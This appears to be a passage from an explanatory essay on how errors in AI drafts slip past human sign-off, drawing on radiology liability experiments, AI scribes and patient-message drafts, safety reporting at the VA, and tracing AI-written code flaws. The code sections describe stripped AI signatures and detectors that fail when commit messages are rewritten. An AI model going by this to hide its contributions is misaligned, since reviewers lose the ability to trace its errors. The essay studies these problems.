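Medicine is a better test of sign-off, because a doctor who signs a report is professionally responsible for its contents. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. Some read nothing about AI, while others learned how an AI had interpreted the same scan.

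Jurors were harsher on a radiologist who had disagreed with an AI that spotted the problem than on one whose AI had also missed it. But Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)*, report that radiologists whose AI had also missed the problem were not significantly less likely to be found liable than those who had worked without AI. If the AI's miss influenced the radiologist, it is a passed-on error, but the verdict would look much the same as if no AI had been used.

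In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same team then varied the order of the radiologist's work. In every version, the AI correctly flagged the bleed, the radiologist overruled it, and the patient suffered the same brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a double reading would help a radiologist whose AI had also missed the bleed.

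The results differ slightly for treatment decisions. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated an American experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which had been run with 2,000 people. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor chose either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, following or going against an AI's advice. They rated how reasonable the decision was from 1 to 7.

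Comparing doctors who gave the same dose shows the AI's effect most clearly. American participants rated a nonstandard dose at 5.16 if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if the doctor had chosen it against the AI's advice. For a standard dose, the ratings were 5.45 and 5.03. Following the AI's advice therefore raised the rating by about 0.4 points for either dose. The 248 German doctors in the study were also more forgiving of a nonstandard dose if an AI had recommended it, but the German public was not. In these cases, the AI's recommendation slightly reduced the blame placed on the doctor, who still had to answer for the decision.

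### The case for holding the signer responsible

Elish herself accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way. Accountability also gives people a reason to check the AI's work. Checking a fee against the price list takes Maria half a minute, and she is more likely to do it if a wrong fee is her problem. If "the AI wrote it" were an excuse, the people best placed to catch errors would have less reason to look for them.

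Injured people also need someone to claim against. A patient knows who the doctor is and can argue about what a competent doctor would have done. Proving a defect in a neural network is much harder, and Htin notes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that even the developers often cannot explain how a model went wrong. A signature is also useful only because it commits the signer. The next doctor to read a clinical note relies on a qualified person having vouched for it, and that assurance would be of little use if it covered only the sentences the signer had typed.

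This argument is strong where the signer can realistically check the work, as Maria could. It is weaker where a hospital buys an AI because it detects patterns that doctors can't. Htin argues that a law requiring human oversight of such an AI is in effect "mandating a breach of duty". He would also place duties on the developer, on the principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm with the least expense or effort. In Maria's case that could be either her or the vendor, since she can check one email in half a minute and the vendor can fix the price search for every customer at once.

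People may also feel less responsible when they have no real choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants supervised a simulated drone through ten emergencies, while an AI limited them to six, four, two or one of the possible actions. Those with a single option felt less responsible if the drone crashed, but they did not hold the AI or its developer any more responsible. An inbox that offers Maria one draft and a send button is slightly less restrictive, since she can edit the text, but it also steers her towards a single option.

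If jurors behave as the mock juries did, punishing doctors for overruling a correct AI but not punishing them any more for sharing its mistakes, a doctor's safest course is to agree with the AI. Liability then encourages doctors to agree rather than check. Radiologists are divided about who should be responsible. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome from an AI system, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

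### Where responsibility and the record conflict

Holding the signer responsible doesn't require leaving the AI out of the record. Maria can answer for the $180 while the form states that the assistant wrote it, and judging her fairly depends on having that information. American courts often assess negligence with a formula that Htin uses throughout his article: a person is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

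Suppose Maria's half-minute check costs the company 25 cents in wages and a wrong fee costs it $300. If the assistant gets 40 drafts in 1,000 wrong, each unchecked draft loses the company $12 on average, and skipping the check is plainly careless. If it gets one draft in 100,000 wrong, the average loss is 0.3 cents, and checking every fee would waste money. Whether Maria was careless depends on the assistant's error rate, which can't be seen from the "staff error" entries.

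The people who hold the evidence also face the blame. When her manager asks what happened, Maria can say that she misread the price list, which is an ordinary slip, or that she sent an AI's draft without checking it, which sounds worse and may break a company rule. The Melbourne survey's findings on hidden AI use suggest that many people would keep quiet, although the survey did not cover concealing errors.

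A hospital faces a similar choice when it decides whether to keep the AI's reading of each scan. The mock-jury results suggest that a saved reading helps the radiologist little if the AI also missed the problem and hurts considerably if the AI caught it. The hospital has to set its policy before it knows which kind of case will reach court, so a cautious lawyer might advise keeping nothing. That would destroy the evidence of the AI's mistakes as well as its successes. The chemotherapy results give a reason to keep records, because a doctor who followed the AI's advice would want to be able to prove it.

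Vendors have their own reason to stress the user's duty. Elish describes a 2015 Tesla proposal for drivers to "sign off" on each automated lane change by pressing the turn signal. Elon Musk said that drivers using that year's Autosteer software could almost take their hands off the wheel, but that this was "not a case of abdicating responsibility". Such a warning may be sound safety advice, but it also helps the company argue that any crash was the driver's fault. Amazon's "user error" explanation of the AWS outage helped the company in the same way, whether or not it was correct. AJMC (2026) reports that Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the radiology experiments, expects AI vendors to be better placed than doctors to protect themselves from liability. Vendors also often hold the most detailed logs, which makes them best able to show the AI's part in an error, but they may have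 the least to gain from doing so.

People can also blame the AI for a human mistake, as happened after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anyone who expects blame to shift to an AI, as it did in Hohenstein and Jung's experiment, has a reason to exaggerate its role. Self-reports can therefore overstate or understate the AI's role, depending on whether people expect admitting its involvement to help or hurt them.

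Legal rules can change the parties' incentives. Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, as Htin describes it, a court must presume that an AI system caused the harm if the system's technical complexity makes this excessively difficult for the victim to prove. The developer can rebut the presumption with evidence such as logs, so a developer that kept no logs is in a weaker position. But the presumption matters only when someone brings a claim, and Maria's customer probably has little reason to bring one because they already have the $300 back. Htin would also require companies that use AI to report major failures and near misses to a central database, because confidentiality agreements and internal files can otherwise hide them.

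## Drafted messages and clinical notes: how many AI errors pass human review

Many doctors and nurses now work much as Maria does. An AI drafts a reply to a patient or a note about a visit, and a clinician checks and signs it. Some of the best evidence for the first two premises, that AI drafts contain consequential errors and that reviewers pass some of them on, comes from medicine. Researchers there can script a consultation or a patient's question, so they know what a correct draft would contain.

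### From the patient's words to the clinician's signature

Nearly 90% of American health systems have a *patient portal*, a secure website or app through which patients write to their care team. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI that drafts the replies. When a message arrives, the hospital's software sends it to a language model, along with standing instructions and sometimes part of the patient's record. The draft appears below the message. The clinician can edit it or write a reply from scratch, and either way the patient receives a message from the clinician.

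An *ambient scribe* records a consultation and writes the clinical note. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) explains that it combines three kinds of software: speech recognition turns the sound into text, another program identifies who was speaking, and a language model summarises the conversation. Each can introduce errors, so the scribe may get a drug's name wrong, record a mother's symptom as her child's, or leave a symptom out of the summary.

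*For the record*, a review of voice tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a comparison in which AI scribes drafted the note for a 15-minute visit in about a minute. With most of the products, the clinician had to copy and paste the draft into the patient's record. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. The clinician signs the note after editing it.

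### How often the drafts are wrong

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two popular commercial scribes on scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits. A researcher read the patient's lines and a junior doctor read the physician's. Two different doctors read each script to each product, which produced 44 draft notes. The doctors then checked the notes and found 127 errors in 31 of them (70%).

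| Type of error | What it means | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Key information is missing | 88 | 69% |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | Correct, but doesn't belong there | 19 | 15% |
| Addition | Inappropriate or irrelevant information added | 10 | 8% |
| Wrong output | An incorrect detail, such as the wrong test | 10 | 8% |

Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's, and the second product put far more text in the wrong place. A clinic that switches products may therefore have to teach its doctors to look for different mistakes.

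These counts don't show how many of the errors could have hurt someone. Asgari and colleagues graded severity in a 2025 study, summarised in the US Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). They found a rate of 1.5% for hallucinations (content the AI had made up) and 3.5% for omissions of relevant sentences. They classed 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions as major, meaning that they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

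The 1.5% rate is per sentence, so it can't be compared directly with the 70%, which is a share of whole notes. If 1.5% of sentences are hallucinations and they occur at random, a note of 30 sentences has about a 36% chance of containing at least one.

The Auditor General of Ontario's 2026 audit, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, examined how the Canadian province had approved 20 AI scribes for doctors to buy. Each vendor had run its product on the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals had checked the notes. Twelve of the 20 products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine made things up, such as "no masses found" when nobody in the recording had discussed masses. Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two notes.

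All 20 passed anyway, because accuracy had no minimum and counted for only 4% of the score, compared with 30% for an established presence in Ontario. A vendor could have scored zero for accuracy and still won approval.

The audit used only two recordings, so it can't give an error rate for ordinary consultations, and a single difficult drug name could explain many of the 12 failures. On the other hand, the vendors produced the notes offline. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the auditors point out that a vendor could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result.

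Drafted messages have been tested less in this way. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which doctors examined GPT-4's replies to 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients and judged that about 7% of the replies posed a risk of severe harm or death.

Premise 1 therefore holds for the versions of these tools that researchers tested. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and Ontario's list of approved scribes dates from April 2025, so current products may well do better. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, calls the inaccuracies in Ontario a manageable risk, provided that buyers are disciplined and humans review the notes. It also describes a national plan to give up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a scribe for a year, so much depends on how well that review works.

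### Twenty physicians and four wrong drafts

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025) is the most direct test of premise 2. Joshua Biro, who also led the scribe study, ran this simulation with some of the same colleagues. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, they recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI drafts and edited the drafts until they were ready to "send".

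Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four drafts that contained serious errors. One misspelled a medication's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

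Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the wrong drafts, and only one physician corrected all four.

For each draft containing an error, seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent it unchanged, and another four to eight edited it but left the error in. An edited message is therefore weak evidence that somebody checked the facts, and a hospital that counted edits to estimate the share of errors its reviewers catch would overestimate it.

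Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the tool's performance and 75% believed its drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant, since complacency tends to grow as a system becomes more reliable. If so, a better model would produce fewer errors, but its users might catch a smaller share of them, and the one-third figure could not be assumed to hold for a newer product.

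The sample was only 20 physicians. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the true share among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The researchers also chose the four errors, so the catch rate may differ for the mix of errors in a real inbox. No real patient was waiting for a reply, and physicians might take more care over a real child, or less at the end of a day with forty messages left.

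The simulation also had no control group of physicians who answered the same messages without a draft. Some of the 15 who missed the signs of ketoacidosis might have missed them anyway. The error counts as the AI's under the origin test, but the study can't show how much difference the AI made, as the counterfactual test requires.

*For the record*, an older paper, reports much more encouraging results for human review, which reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If those figures are shares of notes and review added no errors of its own, it removed all such errors from nearly 88% of the affected notes.

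The difference between one third and 88% is plausibly due to both the kind of error and the kind of review. When speech recognition mishears a word, the resulting sentence often makes no sense, so a reader notices it. A language model's advice about stomach viruses reads well and would be right for many children who are vomiting. A hospital that pays transcriptionists to correct notes will also catch more errors than one that relies on a doctor to check them between appointments.

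Surveys of working doctors show how often they find errors to correct, but not what share of errors they catch. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners (GPs) in August 2025, of whom 141 used an AI scribe. Of those users, 32% said errors occurred often or always, and 44% found errors in 10% to 30% of their notes. Just over half called the errors insignificant or minor, while 14% said they had significant to critical implications.

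Asked how many of their AI-written notes they corrected, 41% said nearly all and 16% said 10% or fewer. The survey can't show whether the second group had good notes or checked them poorly. A GP who never notices an error will report that the scribe doesn't make any. The respondents were volunteers on a doctors' website, and 86% of the users had the same product, Heidi Health.

### Why omissions are hardest to see

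A doctor can spot a wrong drug in a note, but nothing on the screen shows that a symptom is missing, just as nothing showed that the return deadline was missing from Maria's email. Biro and colleagues therefore expect omissions to be the hardest errors to catch, especially if the doctor reviews several notes together after the patients have gone. Of the 141 scribe users in the British survey, 92 saw at least 26 patients a day.

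A good summary also has to leave things out. A 15-minute conversation contains remarks about parking and the weather that don't belong in a medical record, so a shorter note looks better. The reviewer has to distinguish details the scribe rightly dropped from those it should have kept, but neither appear in the draft.

The experiment with 20 physicians provides only modest support for this explanation. Fifteen physicians missed the error in the ketoacidosis case, where the draft left out the urgent diagnosis, but at least 13 missed each of the other errors, including the misspelled drug. With only four errors, a difference of one or two physicians could easily be chance. The frequency of omissions is a stronger reason for concern. If they make up 69% of a scribe's errors, reviewers who caught them at an average rate would still miss more omissions than any other kind of error.

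Omissions are also the least likely errors to lead to a complaint. A patient who reads "no masses found" may remember that nobody examined her, but a specialist who reads a note with no mention of depression has no reason to think the patient brought it up. If the omission comes to light months later, it will look from the record as if the doctor never asked or never wrote down the answer.

### Drafts that clinicians ignore or rewrite

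In the early pilots, clinicians used only a minority of the AI's drafts, so they were not simply accepting whatever it wrote. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), Soumik Mandal and colleagues analysed automatic logs for 75 doctors, nurses and other staff at a large New York health system, covering more than 55,000 patient messages between October 2023 and August 2024. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, staff clicked "Start with Draft" in 19.4% of the cases where the system showed them a draft.

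The share rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved the instructions to the model. Staff who started with a draft took a median of 331 seconds to reply, compared with 355 for those who started from scratch. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no reply, so staff had many drafts to ignore.

Other hospitals had similar results. In the pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used between 12% and 36% of drafts. In one pilot, they used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low adoption in real-world pilots and that nearly all drafts needed edits before sending. In the simulation, by contrast, more than a third of the physicians sent each wrong draft unedited. Those physicians had a draft for every message and their task was to edit drafts, whereas staff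 in the pilots could skip them.

Errors in unused drafts can't reach patients, so low use protects patients whatever the reason for it. For a rough estimate of how much, suppose an AI writes 1,000 drafts and 7% are dangerous, as in the cancer study. If clinicians used every draft and caught a third of the errors, about 47 dangerous replies would reach patients. If they started from 19.4% of the drafts, chosen at random, and caught the same share of errors, about nine would. The three rates come from different hospitals and different kinds of message, so the comparison between 47 and nine is more useful than either number.

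But low use doesn't mean that clinicians detected the errors. In New York, they preferred shorter drafts with more information, and physicians and support staff liked different tones. A doctor who skips a draft because it is too long hasn't reviewed it. The log records the click but not the reason for it, so it can't show how often staff caught errors in the drafts they did use. Use may have risen since 2024 as the models improved, which would weaken the protection that low use provides.

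*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much rewriting AI drafts need. The researchers had models answer patients' messages and compared these answers with replies clinicians had written. According to the paper, the hospital network was not using such models for live messages, so the study can't show how often doctors reject a draft. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* nevertheless presents it as a study of a portal that uses AI to draft replies.

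The measure combines *precision*, the share of the AI's draft that matches something in the clinician's reply, with *recall*, the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. Their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either is low, estimates how much editing the draft would save. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.43 and an overall score of 0.26, so a clinician would still have had to do about three quarters of the editing.

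When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the score was 0.24, so clinicians' replies differed from one another at least as much as from the best model's drafts. This suggests that heavy rewriting is often a matter of judgement and style. Anyone who compares saved drafts with sent messages to find AI errors will have to separate the corrections from many harmless changes.

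One difference between the models and the clinicians does matter for safety. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and offered a medical assessment in 34%, while models without special instructions did so in 2% and 89%, respectively. Dartmouth gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The physician asked whether she could be pregnant. The AI suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, which could be the wrong answer even if nothing in the reply was false.

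### Notes and messages written without AI

Clinicians also make mistakes when they write without AI. Togunwa and Platt (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, point to copying forward, in which a clinician reuses text from an earlier note along with its errors. They don't say how often this happens. They argue that the important question is how AI changes the number, spread and visibility of errors, and they suspect that AI errors are more uniform across visits and harder to notice.

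A fair comparison would have experts check AI-drafted notes and unaided notes against recordings of the same kinds of visit. Ekstrom examined six peer-reviewed evaluations of AI scribes in real clinics and found that none reported a structured comparison of how faithfully the two kinds of note recorded the patient's story. Most measured time saved and clinician satisfaction. Some of the hospitals may have made the comparison privately.

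Without it, a hospital can't tell whether its AI scribe adds errors or only replaces the ones its doctors would have made. The scribe might even improve the notes. In the British survey, 55% of scribe users rated the AI's notes as better than standard documentation, though they were judging a tool they had chosen to use.

In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, primary care physicians rated AI drafts and staff-written replies. The AI drafts matched the staff replies on information quality and did better on communication, although the physicians more often found them unhelpful or irrelevant. The raters often disagreed, and a rare but dangerous mistake may not show up in a general quality rating.

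The missing baseline limits conclusions about whether scribes make care safer or more dangerous. It matters less for the argument about incident counts, which depends only on how many errors began with the AI and how they were recorded.

### What a patient-safety report can show

The VA is the clearest test of whether a safety-reporting system can tell an AI scribe's error from a clinician's. Its staff can use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patients' information. The VA Office of Inspector General found 135 prompts that staff had shared with colleagues, 56 of them for writing clinical notes. One of the VA's online discussion groups about the tools had 10,997 active users over 90 days.

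The VA's hospitals and the Department of Defense share a system for reporting medical errors and near misses. It receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

The VA had no way of identifying which notes an AI had written, and the form's list of causes had no option for AI, so AI errors could have gone unrecorded, though the empty search doesn't prove that any did. The VA's lead on AI and patient safety told the inspectors that a safety manager might classify a report by what happened to the patient and never identify the AI's role. "It's very tricky," the official said. "We don't have the best answer yet." Besides having no count of AI errors, the VA couldn't measure how much its staff used the chat tools for clinical work.

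The VA classed its ambient scribe, then in a pilot, as "high-impact", which requires testing before use and continued monitoring. It did not class the chat tools that way, though many staff used them for the same job, because its leaders thought of them as something like a search engine and stressed the user's responsibility. After the inspectors raised concerns, the VA planned to add an AI category to the reporting form and to teach staff to recognise AI's part in an incident. It aims to finish its guidance on the chat tools by April 2027.

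A new category will help only if the person filling in the form knows that an AI wrote the passage. The doctor who signed the note may know, but a safety manager who opens the record six months later sees ordinary text. Medical-device reports also depend on the reporter knowing this. They are another possible route in England, where the National Health Service tells its organisations to use only AI scribes registered as medical devices.

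The OECD's incident monitor has an entry on AI scribes, *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026). The entry describes the auditor's report, whose accuracy findings came from simulated recordings, so it records no error in a real patient's notes.

Ontario's auditors recommended that AI scribes require doctors to confirm they have reviewed each note, a step the province had not mandated. This might make doctors pause and catch more errors, or they might click the confirmation without checking. It could also make incident records more misleading, because if a wrong drug gets through, the file will contain the doctor's signature and a statement that the doctor checked the note, but nothing to show that the scribe chose the drug.

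## Code: AI contributions recorded as human work

A programmer's sign-off leaves more evidence than a doctor's. Most software teams keep their code in a *repository*, which preserves past versions of every file. Anyone who finds a faulty line can usually look up the change that introduced it and the name attached. Some AI coding tools add their own names too. Code should therefore be the easiest place for outsiders to separate AI errors from human ones, if they can do so at all.

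### What a commit records

Programmers add work to a repository in *commits*. Each commit stores the new state of the files, the date, a short message describing the change, and an author's name and email address. Git, the program that manages most repositories, normally takes the name from the settings on the programmer's computer. It does not record whether the named author typed a line or accepted it from an AI.

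An *authorship signature* is a mark in the repository showing that an AI tool took part. Agents that work independently often have their own accounts. Devin's commits, for example, name a Devin bot as the author. Agents that run on a programmer's machine commit under the programmer's account, much as Kiro acted with an engineer's permissions in the AWS outage. The only sign of the agent may be a line at the end of the commit message, such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude", in a format programmers already used to credit colleagues.

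These lines are optional. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code's users can replace its line with any text, and that users and administrators can each turn off the line that Cursor, another coding tool, adds.

Inline suggestions, an older kind of AI help, usually leave no signature. Suppose Tom, a programmer at Maria's company, is writing the code that calculates the fee for ending a lease early. He types the first line, GitHub Copilot suggests the next ten, and he accepts them. The editor inserts the text as if he had typed it. When he commits the file, Git stores the finished text under his name. If the suggested code charges every customer the fee for the smaller machine, the repository will record the mistake as Tom's.

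Signatures can also become less informative as code enters a project. Programmers often group several commits into a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers review before accepting the changes. Some signatures appear only on the pull request, so they don't show who wrote each commit in it. Maintainers may then combine the commits into one, which records the AI's work and the person's as a single entry. People also keep editing the code. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of the accepted pull requests from Claude Code underwent further changes.

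### Tracing a flaw back to an AI tool

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* uses these signatures to count security flaws that AI tools introduced. SSLab is the university's Systems Software & Security Lab, and "vibe coding" means having an AI write software without reading the code closely. As Vibe Security Radar's account of its method explains, the researchers work backwards from published flaws:

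1. **Advisory.** They collect public security advisories, which are notices about flaws in particular pieces of software. Many have a CVE number, an identifier from a shared international list.
2. **Fixing commit.** They look for the commit that repaired the flaw. The lines it changed show where the flaw was.
3. **Introducing commit.** A Git command called "blame" shows which commit last changed each line. The researchers use it to find the commit that put the faulty lines there.
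4. **Signature check.** They search that commit for an AI tool's co-author line, a bot's email address or a similar mark.
5. **Causal review.** A language model with access to the repository first works out what the flaw is and then judges whether AI-written code contributed to it.

The project had confirmed 74 cases among 43,849 advisories by March 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Code Tools Linked to Increased Vulnerabilities in Software*. A later version of the dashboard, covering the period to 24 March, shows 78 cases among 46,831 advisories.

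Dividing one number by the other gives 0.17%. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, warns against reading this as the share of flaws that AI causes. The researchers found clear evidence of AI in 74 cases. They detected none in the rest, but AI may still have written some of that code. The dashboard also shows that the project had found a fix for only 24% of the advisories, leaving roughly 35,600 that it could not trace to any commit.

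The method can also wrongly include cases. The last commit to change a line may only have moved or reformatted it. A co-author line applies to the whole commit, so the AI may have written 200 lines while the programmer wrote the faulty one. The causal review should remove such cases, but the reviewer is itself an AI (the dashboard names GPT-5.4), and Georgia Tech SSLab warns that the results may contain errors. The lab calls its numbers "a strict lower bound", which is true only if the confirmed cases are right.

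Even so, they are good evidence for the first two premises. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* classes 14 of the 74 flaws as critical and 25 as high risk. Some let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer or get past a login. Each flaw was a passed-on error because it was still in the code when the code was released. We can't calculate a catch rate from the tracker, because a flaw that a programmer removes before release doesn't get an advisory.

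Zhao says AI models tend to repeat the same mistakes, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one project can search thousands of others for it. Defenders can do the same, but only if somebody has recognised that AI introduced the first flaw.

The project found about 18 cases in 2025, then six in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. The rise may reflect more AI code rather than worse AI code, because use of AI coding tools was also growing. Zhao said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* that Claude Code alone accounted for over 4% of public commits on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code.

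### The estimate of 400 to 700 cases

Zhao believes the true number is five to ten times what the project detects, or "roughly 400 to 700 cases across the open-source ecosystem". His example is OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, which has more than 300 security advisories. He says its developers rely heavily on vibe coding but have removed most traces of the AI tools, so his team can confirm only about 20 cases.

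If AI wrote the faulty code in all 300, the right multiplier for OpenClaw would be 15. If AI was involved in 100 to 200, the multiplier would be between five and ten. That is plausible for a project built this way, but the advisories don't show how many of the flaws came from human-written code.

OpenClaw is also hard to generalise from. A project whose contributors leave every signature in place needs a multiplier close to one. At a company where everybody works as Tom does, AI could cause many flaws and the tracker would confirm none, so no multiplier would give the right answer. The researchers probably noticed OpenClaw because the gap there was so large.

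Even if AI caused all 300 of OpenClaw's flaws, the total would be about 354, assuming that the project's 20 cases are among the 74 and that the tracker missed nothing elsewhere. That is below 400, the low end of Zhao's range, so the range can be right only if other projects have many hidden cases. Some very likely exist, given how many programmers use inline suggestions, but the OpenClaw data don't indicate how many.

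Measuring the multiplier would require a sample of unsigned flaws whose origin is known from other evidence, such as logs made when the code was written. Until such a sample exists, the figure rests on an informed judgement about how typical OpenClaw is. It also covers only flaws that somebody found and published, and Zhao points out that many flaws never receive a public identifier.

### Why tools that sign their work look worse

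ThreatCluster attributes 27 of the 35 cases from March 2026 to Claude Code. Zhao says Claude Code leads mostly because it "always leaves a signature", which is true of its default behaviour, whereas Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace.

Suppose two tools each introduce 100 flaws. One signs 90% of its commits and the other 10%. If the flaws are spread evenly across commits, the tracker can find 90 from the first tool and 10 from the second. A company choosing between them might pick the second, although they are equally safe. The first tool's maker could improve its position on the chart by signing fewer commits, without fixing anything.

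A fairer comparison would divide the flaws found in a tool's signed commits by the number of its signed commits. This excludes unsigned work from both figures and gives a reasonable estimate if signed and unsigned work are about equally good. The number of signed commits can vary widely between tools. Horikawa and colleagues found 141,034 commits with Claude Code's signature and 27,179 from Copilot's own account in the repositories they studied. With about five times as many signed commits, Claude Code would have about five times as many traceable flaws even if its code were no worse than Copilot's.

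### Recognising AI work without a signature

The maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request, believing an AI had written it. The pull request changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and none of its commits had an AI signature. The contributor replied that they had used AI tools only for autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but as Horikawa and colleagues point out, the available evidence doesn't show who was right.

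Zhao thinks software could do better, because AI-written code "has a recognizable feel to it". His team is building models to identify it from the code alone. Two large studies from 2026 suggest this will be difficult.

Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, searched the text of 6,618 GitHub pull requests that a public dataset had labelled as human because they came from people's accounts. Ghaleb found explicit signs of AI, such as a co-author line naming a tool or a link to an AI session, in 334 of them (5.0%). Researchers who use such data to compare human and AI code will therefore attribute some of the AI's mistakes to people.

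Ghaleb then removed the explicit signs and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. On samples with equal numbers of AI and human pull requests, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.89. F1 is the harmonic mean of *precision*, here the share of flagged pull requests that came from AI, and *recall*, the share of AI pull requests that the classifier flagged. The score was 0.85 when the classifier used only the description of the change and 0.65 when it used only the code.

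The classifier clearly detected some AI work recorded as human. It rated 87 of the "human" pull requests as more than 90% likely to be an agent's, and 39% of those contained explicit signs of AI that it had not been shown. It rated 693 (10.5%) of the "human" pull requests as more likely AI than not. Ghaleb treats this as an upper limit on the mislabelling, but the true figure could be higher, because the classifier would miss AI work that reads like a person's.

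An earlier paper, *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026), reported a more impressive figure, an F1 score of 97.2% at identifying which of five agents had submitted a pull request. But every pull request in that test came from an agent, whereas someone investigating Tom's code would first have to find out whether an AI was involved at all. Even with the choice narrowed to five agents, the classifier recognised only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests.

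### Why a good score can still mean mostly false alarms

Horikawa and colleagues ran a tougher test on individual commits. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established public repositories and labelled the agents' commits by their signatures. They then hid the signatures and tested whether detectors could find the agents' commits in repositories not used in training. This is close to a direct test of premise 4, that nobody can later determine what the AI contributed.

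The best detectors reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.859. This means that, given one agent commit and one human commit chosen at random, they score the agent's commit higher about six times in seven. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUC of 1.

That sounds good enough to be useful, but a real repository doesn't contain equal numbers of agent and human commits. In the test data, agents had signed 5.9% of the commits. Out of 1,000 commits, that means 59 by agents and 941 by people. The detector with the best precision would do the following:

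| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commits | 29 | 30 | 59 |
| Human commits | 59 | 882 | 941 |
| Total | 88 | 912 | 1,000 |

The detector wrongly flags only about 6% of the human commits. But there are 16 times as many human commits as agent commits, so it raises 59 false alarms, twice the number of correct flags. Only 33% of its flags are right, and it misses half of the agent commits. With the same error rates on 500 agent commits and 500 human commits, it would flag about 249 agent commits and 31 human ones, and 89% of its flags would be right.

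A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. Of the 1% of commits that another of the researchers' detectors scored highest, the agents had written 32%. A more capable model didn't help much either. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, with no special training for the task, ranked commits about as well as that second detector, but at the real share of agent commits, only about 15% of those it flagged would have been the agents' work.

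Some of the 59 false alarms may be correct detections. The study labelled a commit "human" if it had no recognised AI signature, and Ghaleb's results show that such labels can hide AI work. The true precision could therefore be higher than 33%, though nobody knows by how much. The study could also overstate how well the detectors work, because the commits it labelled as AI still had their signatures. Someone who removes a signature may also rewrite the message, which would make the commit harder to recognise.

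The detectors rely mostly on the commit message. In a typical repository, Claude Code's median commit message was 73 words long, compared with 10 for people. When Claude Code's commits were compared with human ones of similar size from the same repository and month, the detectors' AUC fell to 0.60 at best. With only the code to examine, it was close to chance. A detector that depends on long messages would lose much of its power if Anthropic shortened Claude Code's default message. People's messages have also been getting longer, which narrows the gap.

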